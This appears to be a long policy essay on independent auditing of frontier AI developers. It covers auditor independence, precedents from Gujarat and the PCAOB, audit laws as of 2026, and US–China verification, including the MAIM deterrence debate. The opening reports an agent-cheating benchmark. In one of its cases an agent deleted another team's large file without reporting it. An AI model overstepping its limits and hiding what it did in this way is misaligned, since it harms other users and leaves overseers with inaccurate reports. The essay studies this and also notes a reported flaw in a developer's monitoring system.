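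One cheating test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
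|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The Anthropic and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an auditor who examined only Neon would judge the company's products far too favourably.

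Each figure is an average over the scenarios, which can hide a weakness concentrated in one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. Gray Swan's rates are not comparable with AISI's, because AISI counted attempts to cheat on hacking tests. The tracker is most useful for comparing models on the same tasks, including models from companies that publish little, but it cannot show what happens inside a developer.

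### Whether developers act on the findings

An audit is of limited use if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines whether developers respond to outside findings. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and then searched for public responses.

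Of the 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on record. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the evaluation. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% can include warnings that companies acted on, because a developer that fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as having no response. Fixes for problems that AISI or CAISI found before a launch are especially likely to go unrecorded, because the developer can make them before the public sees the model. The study may also overstate what companies did, since a documented measure may not work. And the researchers had to judge which findings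 were significant and which responses were proportionate. One of them, Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the GovAI paper and *Frontier AI Auditing*, had argued for stronger outside scrutiny before the study came out.

Even if companies routinely fix the problems evaluators find, almost nobody outside the companies can confirm it. The remedy need not be expensive. For each serious finding, a developer could publicly say whether it has fixed the problem, disputes it or accepts the risk, and the evaluator could then test the fixes. The Belfer paper recommends formal procedures for responses and follow-up, like those in food, drug and transport safety.

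### When the model changes before the report appears

Gray Swan lists five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Even the quickest audit in the AAL scheme takes a few weeks. If a developer replaces its main model every ten weeks and audits begin on release day, a three-week audit gives the public an up-to-date report for seven weeks out of ten, while a three-month audit ends after the model has been replaced.

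Brundage and colleagues answer that auditors should review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine releases and incidents as they occur, and use automated tools to watch for daily changes in how a product behaves. This approach works best for findings about the company. For example, METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring system that replacing the model would not have removed. Findings about a model's alignment go out of date much faster, so the worry about outdated audits is justified for them.

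Letting findings lapse after a change also allows a developer to get rid of a bad result by making a small update. Auditors could prevent this by letting only favourable findings lapse and keeping unfavourable ones in force until a new test shows that the problem is gone.

The best argument for continuous embedded assessments is that evaluators who stay in the building can follow the changes. However, there may not be enough evaluators. Having two specialists for each of GovAI's three areas at five developers would take 30 full-time people, whereas the first pilot used one person for three weeks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation groups may have to take staff away from testing models before release. Evaluators who work inside a company all year also have more to lose if it asks them to leave.

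## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditors

How far outsiders can rely on an audit depends on who selects the auditor, pays it, sets the scope of its work, controls what it publishes and can remove it. A developer that can remove its evaluators may never need to do so, because evaluators who want to stay can guess what would get them removed.

A developer that selects its auditor can look for a lenient one, and a developer that pays the auditor can hint that it may not renew the contract. If the developer sets the scope, it can limit an honest audit to the wrong questions. If it controls publication, it can withhold an unwelcome report. An auditor may be honest despite all this, but readers of the report can't tell whether it was.

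AI developers today hold most of the powers to appoint, pay and check their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for relying entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This slightly overstates the problem, since AISI and CAISI test models at public expense. But they still need a developer's cooperation to access a model before release.

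### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where highly polluting plants had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

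Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

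Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

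The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. The average change was modest, but the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could shut them down. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

The researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Central payment alone might have achieved little, since an auditor on a flat fee has no financial reason to climb the chimney and take measurements.

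The conflict of interest carries over to AI and is probably worse there. An auditor in Gujarat that upset the owner of one plant had hundreds of other possible clients, but an AI evaluator with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

Back-checks are harder to copy. Suppose an auditor does one audit a year, can earn an extra $200,000 by being lenient, and holds a licence worth $5 million in future profits, which it loses if the regulator proves leniency. The regulator rechecks one audit in ten and proves leniency in half of the lenient audits it rechecks. Leniency then costs the auditor 0.1 × 0.5 × $5 million = $250,000 on average, more than it earns. In Gujarat, an engineer with a working instrument could compare two numbers, but someone rechecking an AI audit might have to decide whether a judgement about a model's alignment was lenient or just mistaken.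 If the regulator can prove leniency in only a fifth of such cases, the expected cost falls to $100,000, half of what the auditor gains by being lenient.

A regulator rechecking audits could concentrate on questions that have a right answer, such as whether the auditors opened the logs they cite, whether a repeated test gives the same score, and whether a developer that reported 300 trials had run 400. The developer would have to keep a copy of the audited model so that the tests are repeated on the same model.

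Random assignment also puts developers' secrets at risk, a problem that factories mostly didn't have. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the same few evaluators would go from one company to its closest rival and learn the secrets of both. Confidentiality agreements and supervised access reduce this danger, but a developer still has better grounds to object to a particular auditor than a dye factory had.

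### The overseer created after Enron

Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but almost everything else about the arrangement has changed. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, and in 2000 had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting.

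The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised legislators on AI audit bills, cites Andersen's collapse in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. Andersen is an odd example, because its partners knew they were risking the firm's reputation and signed off on Enron's accounts anyway. One office stood to lose Enron's fees the next year, while the whole firm would bear the damage from a scandal that might never come.

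Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Before that, American accountants had largely reviewed one another. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects a selection of audits and penalizes firms for bad ones. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and most others at least once every three years. A levy on public companies provides most of its funding, so no single company can cut it off.

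The act also took control of the audit contract away from the managers who prepare the accounts. A committee of independent directors now hires and oversees the auditor and sets its pay, though the money still comes from the company. An audit firm may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must rotate off the audit after five years.

Inspection seems to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. But in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the PCAOB still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. The share across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose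 many audits because they are risky.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the Senate dropped the idea. The Federation of American Scientists says recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to stay independent and use their own expertise. It concludes that Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors, because the agencies can no longer be relied on as neutral examiners. This would only partly solve the problem, because an administration that controls the agency also controls which auditors get accredited.

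### Five designs for AI

Britain planned to improve the quality and supply of AI auditors while leaving clients to choose and pay them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent firms were a fairly small part of that market. The roadmap estimated that the market's contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if businesses overcame the obstacles to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The department promised £11 million for innovation and a consortium to work on professional standards, including a code of ethics. Britain has since changed government, and the official website now labels the roadmap as the work of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The label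 doesn't mean that the roadmap has been withdrawn or that the current ministers are committed to it.

Accreditation goes further, because a recognised body examines the auditors' competence and impartiality. Desai (2026) makes the case for it in *Schellman CEO*. She would gain from it, since she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. She argues that a firm that helped design a developer's controls should not be trusted to audit them without scrutiny, and that readers may mistake a narrow favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Both points are sound despite her commercial interest. As an example of progress, she cites a joint product from the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC that combines a standard examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Accreditation would keep out incompetent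 auditors, but a developer could still choose the competent auditor it expected to be most favourable.

Under the licensing model, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether AI systems achieve them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for this model and claims that opinion is converging on IVOs. That claim deserves some caution because Fathom has spent two years developing the idea, but its comparison of the competing proposals is still useful. It reports that Anthropic wants government to be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, whereas OpenAI would give government an advisory role. Fathom also criticises OpenAI's proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors. Licensing alone doesn't remove that problem, because a developer may be free to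 choose among the licensees.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job, so developers would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. However, the fee scheme would be opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could decline to join, whereas the plants in Gujarat had to have an audit. Congress could fix this by making participation compulsory.

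An insurer is the one party in these designs that loses its own money if an audit is too generous. American insurers have inspected steam boilers since the nineteenth century for this reason. An insurer could choose the auditor, pay for the work and charge a careless developer more. But it bears losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose a $1 million audit would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. Society would save $5 million on average, so the audit is worth doing. An insurer with a $500 million policy limit would save only $250,000, so it wouldn't pay for the audit. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, better than catastrophes.

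### What is binding in December 2026

Illinois is the only American state that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Apart from the audit requirement, the law closely follows those of California and New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

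The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer can restrict its note-taking or require it to work on the premises. The report must explain the method, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

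These rules are strongest on publication and weakest on scope. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and met the related duties in the act. It doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer can get a clean report by following a weak one. The act also doesn't define "financial interest" or expressly ban an auditor from selling consulting to its client, as Andersen did. Nothing prevents a developer from replacing an auditor that criticizes it after a year.

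California now regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition says nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without being on it. AB 1405 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

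The European Union has binding powers that don't depend on a developer's choice of auditor. The AI Act requires evaluations of models with systemic risk but doesn't require an outsider to carry them out. If the European Commission lacks the information to judge compliance, or needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It sets the scope of the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The power is meant for problems that have already come to the Commission's attention, so it is closer to an investigation than to a yearly audit.

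### What is voluntary

Companies may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and find nobody suitable. The code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 working days. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

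The main voluntary commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

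The accord's audit structure resembles the one that Congress imposed on public companies after Enron, but without the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. As Desai points out, the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The directors oversee the auditors, but the published wording doesn't give the directors the sole right to hire and dismiss them, or require a company to publish the findings.

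Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But the companies signed a specific promise, so a journalist or shareholder can now ask each of them who its auditor is.

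The administration also has a voluntary scheme under which it reviews frontier models itself. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that officials did not plan to publish the scheme, so the public doesn't know which models it covers or what thresholds it uses. A government reviewer doesn't depend on the developer for money, but the public can't judge a review without knowing the standard or the result.

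Connecticut authorised a voluntary IVO pilot in May, according to Fathom. The state sets the safety outcomes, and companies that pass verification can advertise it.

### What is only proposed

Virginia has ordered a study of licensing for IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a federal proposal, is much more detailed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June.

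The draft would make each large developer retain a licensed IVO within a year and have an audit every six months after that. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety framework is adequate, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do. CAISI would license the IVOs and could order an extra audit to reproduce an earlier one's findings, in effect a back-check. An IVO would have to report anything that invalidated its earlier conclusion within seven days of learning of it.

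The draft is weaker on publication. Audit reports would go to CAISI and to state attorneys general who asked for them, and would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The provisions would also expire after three years, and the first audit could come a year after enactment, so there might be only four or five rounds of audits.

| | Status | Who selects and pays | Scope | Publication | Removal |
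|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Binding; audits from 2028 | Developer; fee not tied to results | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework | Summary and redacted report | Developer can switch each year |
| EU Commission's evaluations | Binding power | Commission selects | Compliance or systemic risk | No general duty to publish the full findings | Commission |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developer | Systemic risks of a model | Reports go to the AI Office | Not specified |
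| White House accord | Voluntary | Developer | Whether controls work as intended | Not specified | Not specified |
| Draft federal act | Proposed | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Compliance and adequacy | Confidential reports to officials | CAISI can revoke the licence |

The developer chooses the auditor in every arrangement in the table except the Commission's own evaluations. This is the feature that the Gujarat experiment most clearly calls into question.

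### Whom an audit protects

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, supports outside assessment. But its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

A 2021 New York City law requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias before using them. The group says the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law applies only if a tool substantially replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether an employer that didn't publish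 a report had broken the law or had no duty to publish one.

The American frontier laws deal with catastrophic risk, so by design they do not cover many everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving thousands of people slightly bad medical advice. Fathom would make audits compulsory for catastrophic dangers and voluntary for other harm to people and property. There is a case for this, since auditors are scarce and should begin where one mistake could be irreversible, but a company with a harmful product is the least likely to volunteer for an audit.

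The most serious of the three dangers is that audits will shield companies from liability. Fathom lists "legal clarity" among the rewards for taking part in verification. That can mean a developer knows it won't have to pay for some kinds of harm. A clean audit may also persuade a court that a developer was careful, even if the auditor didn't examine what caused the harm. Lawmakers could limit this by letting an audit count only for the system and the danger it examined, and only if the developer had disclosed everything relevant.

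The federal draft protects the auditors most of all. If a model checked by a licensed IVO caused a catastrophe, people could sue the IVO only over death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An IVO that carelessly missed an obvious flaw would owe nothing. This protection exists because no small evaluator could pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few would take the work if they might have to. A cap on damages would address the same worry and still leave auditors liable for some of the harm. The draft would, however, require CAISI to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turned out not to be safe enough.

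### Auditor shopping, capture and scarce skills

Shopping for a lenient auditor can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe and each auditor independently has a 10% chance of missing the problem. A developer with one assigned auditor has a 10% chance of a clean report. If it can quietly try five and publish the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Assigning auditors prevents this, as would requiring developers to register every audit before it begins and explain any they abandon. Anthropic's policy proposal also calls for safeguards against auditor shopping, according to Fathom.

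Capture is harder to prevent, because it can affect whoever oversees the auditors. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but has not named any members. It also reports that Greg Brockman, who signed the pact for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. A donation doesn't prove that anyone got a favour, but it gives the public a reason to want more than one overseer.

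The federal draft partly provides this, since state attorneys general could receive the reports and sue. But if the US attorney general then brought a case over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore stall a state's lawsuit by filing a weak one of its own. Publishing more of each report would be better protection, because critics could then see what officials had ignored.

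The shortage of experts makes all of this harder. The federal draft would require IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, but many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to. A lifetime ban on former employees would leave too few auditors, so a waiting period and disclosure of shareholdings are more practical. Pooled funding would help evaluators match the salaries developers pay. Audit firms could also divide the work. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. For example, an accountant can check whether a test log is complete without knowing how to jailbreak a model.

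Having too few auditors also makes it hard to punish any of them. Andersen's collapse left four giant accounting firms. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three firms. If only three IVOs could audit a frontier developer, CAISI would have a similar reason to overlook bad work. Paying to train and license more auditors than the work needs would make it easier to revoke a licence.

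## Assurance between rival states

A government can revoke the licence of an auditor that does bad work, but no higher authority can penalize the United States or China in the same way. If the two countries agreed to limit AI, each would have to check on the other, and each might gain by cheating. A state that kept training AI models in secret while its rival stopped could end up with better weapons and a stronger economy. Repeated dealings can give rivals a reason to keep their word, as the section on norms explains, but only if each can find out what the other has done.

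### The inspection trade-off

Rival states seldom agree to arms control, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) traces this to the problem of inspection. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government plan an attack. In the 1990s, American intelligence officers used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. The same services hid Iraq's weapons programmes, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without also learning how to find him.

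A simple example shows when an agreement is possible. Suppose that ending an arms race would save each state 30 points. Undetected cheating would gain a state 50 points, and getting caught would cost it 100. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, honesty pays when

100p > 50(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

Inspections that catch more cheating also expose more secrets. If each state loses 60p points from this exposure, it will accept inspections only when 60p is less than 30, so p must be below 1/2. The two states can therefore agree on inspections that catch between a third and a half of all cheating. If successful cheating gained 100 points, p would have to be above 1/2, and no inspections would satisfy both conditions. If a less revealing method reduced the loss to 40p points, states would accept any p below 3/4, and an agreement would be possible again.

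AI probably increases both the gain from cheating and the harm from exposing sensitive information. An inspector who copies a model's trained parameters has the model itself, unlike one who photographs a missile. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Moscow and Beijing, found that sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

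### Chips and plutonium

Nuclear inspectors look for an agreed amount of material, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a plant's records and its stores differ by that much, inspectors have good reason for alarm.

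Ankit Panda, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that it is much harder to set such a figure for computing power. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends largely on physics, whereas the danger of an AI model also depends on its data, training methods and design. Legislators have set thresholds anyway, but California's is ten times the European Union's. The thresholds also go out of date as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in three years with an eighth of the computing power, well below California's threshold.

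The IAEA's figures also depend on more than physics. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued in 1995 that skilled designers could build a small bomb with about 1 kilogram of plutonium, yet the agency kept its figure of 8 kilograms. Inspectors can work with an imperfect number if states accept it. The plutonium figure has lasted for decades, but states would have to renegotiate an AI figure every year or two, and any state that benefited from the old number would have a reason to stall.

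AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to the analogy more broadly. It argues that AI has no essential input that a group of states can keep from everyone else. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. The article points out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while a slightly better AI model usually brings only a slight advantage. It proposes bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as better models for governing AI. Those bodies work well when states want the same thing, such as aircraft that don't collide, but they offer less help to a state that suspects its rival of secretly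 training a dangerous model.

Hatz argues that much of the value of comparing AI to nuclear technology doesn't depend on the two being alike. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to one of the works in the review, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the non-proliferation treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. China would probably see an American proposal to freeze AI development while American companies lead in much the same way. Nuclear history therefore helps explain how rivals bargain, though it gives AI inspectors little help in deciding what to count.

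### Deterrence by sabotage and its main alternative

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that could begin without a treaty. They expect that if one state sought dominance through superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project, and that each state, knowing this, would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

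The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly hack a data centre's power or cooling systems, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To prevent misunderstandings, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps to one another in advance. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, with an understanding that nobody will fortify them.

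In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, recommends almost the opposite, a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would reassure each other in smaller ways. Each would gather better intelligence on the other's progress, and on accidents and misuse. The United States would keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Above all, it would make its data centres, infrastructure and population better able to withstand an attack.

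| Premise | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| How an advantage arrives | Possibly fast, once AI systems do AI research without people | In many small steps, at different speeds in different fields |
| The main danger | One state dominates the rest or loses control of its AI | A growing number of attacks and accidents, few of them the work of a great power |
| Whether sabotage would work | Yes, because data centres are large, exposed and poorly secured | No, because neither side can hit hundreds of targets without nuclear weapons |
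| Whether a state can tell when to act | Yes, with spying at first and inspections later | No, because there is no obvious threshold and intelligence is unreliable |
| What to do with data centres | Leave them vulnerable | Harden, hide and disperse them |

The evidence from 2026 on the first premise is mixed. AI has improved unevenly, as Mazarr expected, but also very fast. METR found that progress on OpenAI's pretraining loss sped up sevenfold. At that pace, a rival six months behind would trail by what used to be three and a half years of progress. This is one measure at one company and doesn't show that any state could disarm another, but it weakens the argument that gradual progress will leave everyone time to adjust.

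Mazarr's case is stronger on whether sabotage would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer that discovers a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A state that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research, and one that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions.

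The two sides also disagree about the Cold War. Mazarr argues that peace depended on each superpower's ability to strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports Mazarr's argument more than theirs, because China has nuclear weapons to retaliate with and Iran had none.

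Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough odds on the argument for MAIM, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months. If that happens, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%, and the chance that China carries out the sabotage but the United States does not back down is about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These estimates are one researcher's judgement, but if they are roughly right, there would be about two dangerous confrontations for every three successes.

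It could be especially dangerous if each state adopted a different strategy. Suppose the United States followed Mazarr's advice and moved its data centres underground to reassure itself. If China believed in MAIM, it would see the construction as the start of a bid for dominance and might attack before the work was finished. Hiding data centres would also make it harder for either state to gather the intelligence that Mazarr's own strategy requires.

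### When a rival's progress is hard to see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither state can watch the other well enough for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much easier to hide. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost far less than its American counterparts. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to respond, the work may be spread across many laboratories, and a state that catches a spy may assume the spy came to steal the technology rather than monitor it.

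Because of these problems, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence. Or it might miss a new design for AI models and do nothing while China pulled ahead.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 surges in a rival's AI activity are real bids for dominance, and analysts raise the alarm for 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless surges. They would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a leader who attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, there would be about 10 false alarms, and more than four in five alarms would be correct.

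Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Frightened states might attack even without a written doctrine. They also expect that fully automated AI research, the activity they most want to deter, would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice the research. And a state can begin with minor sabotage as a warning, so a false alarm need not start a war.

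The reply is right that the uncertainty exists anyway, but a doctrine influences how leaders respond to an alarm. A government that has prepared and promised to sabotage its rival will find it harder to wait for better evidence. That evidence may also come slowly. Even AISI, with direct access to the models, misjudged how long its hardest hacking range would last, so a foreign intelligence agency could hardly expect to do better.

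Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. An earlier line would be easier to monitor but would also prevent many harmless uses of AI.

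### Tools that could reveal less

Arms-control inspectors have sometimes avoided the trade-off by measuring only what they needed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which looked identical from the outside to the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

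Location checks are AI's closest equivalent to a simple instrument of this kind. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip must sign its answer with a secret key so that a different computer can't reply for it. A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since busy networks also cause delays. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the chip designer Nvidia had built optional software along these lines. It could help to catch smugglers, but knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing.

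To verify how a rival state has used its AI chips, inspectors would need records of that use. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the training the developer had declared. If a secret project used 1% of the chips in a data centre, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that the project had used. But they can't sample chips they don't know about, so the method depends on a complete inventory of chips.

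Inspectors could build that inventory by visiting data centres, counting the chips and comparing the total with the electricity supply. The largest sites are hard to hide because they use so much power and give off so much heat. Counting chips, sealing equipment and installing cameras would require little new technology. *AI Frontiers* has also published an argument that auditors with comprehensive access to the major AI companies could police a slowdown without futuristic tools. They probably could, but they would also learn most of what the companies want to keep from a rival, which is the drawback that Coe and Vaynman describe.

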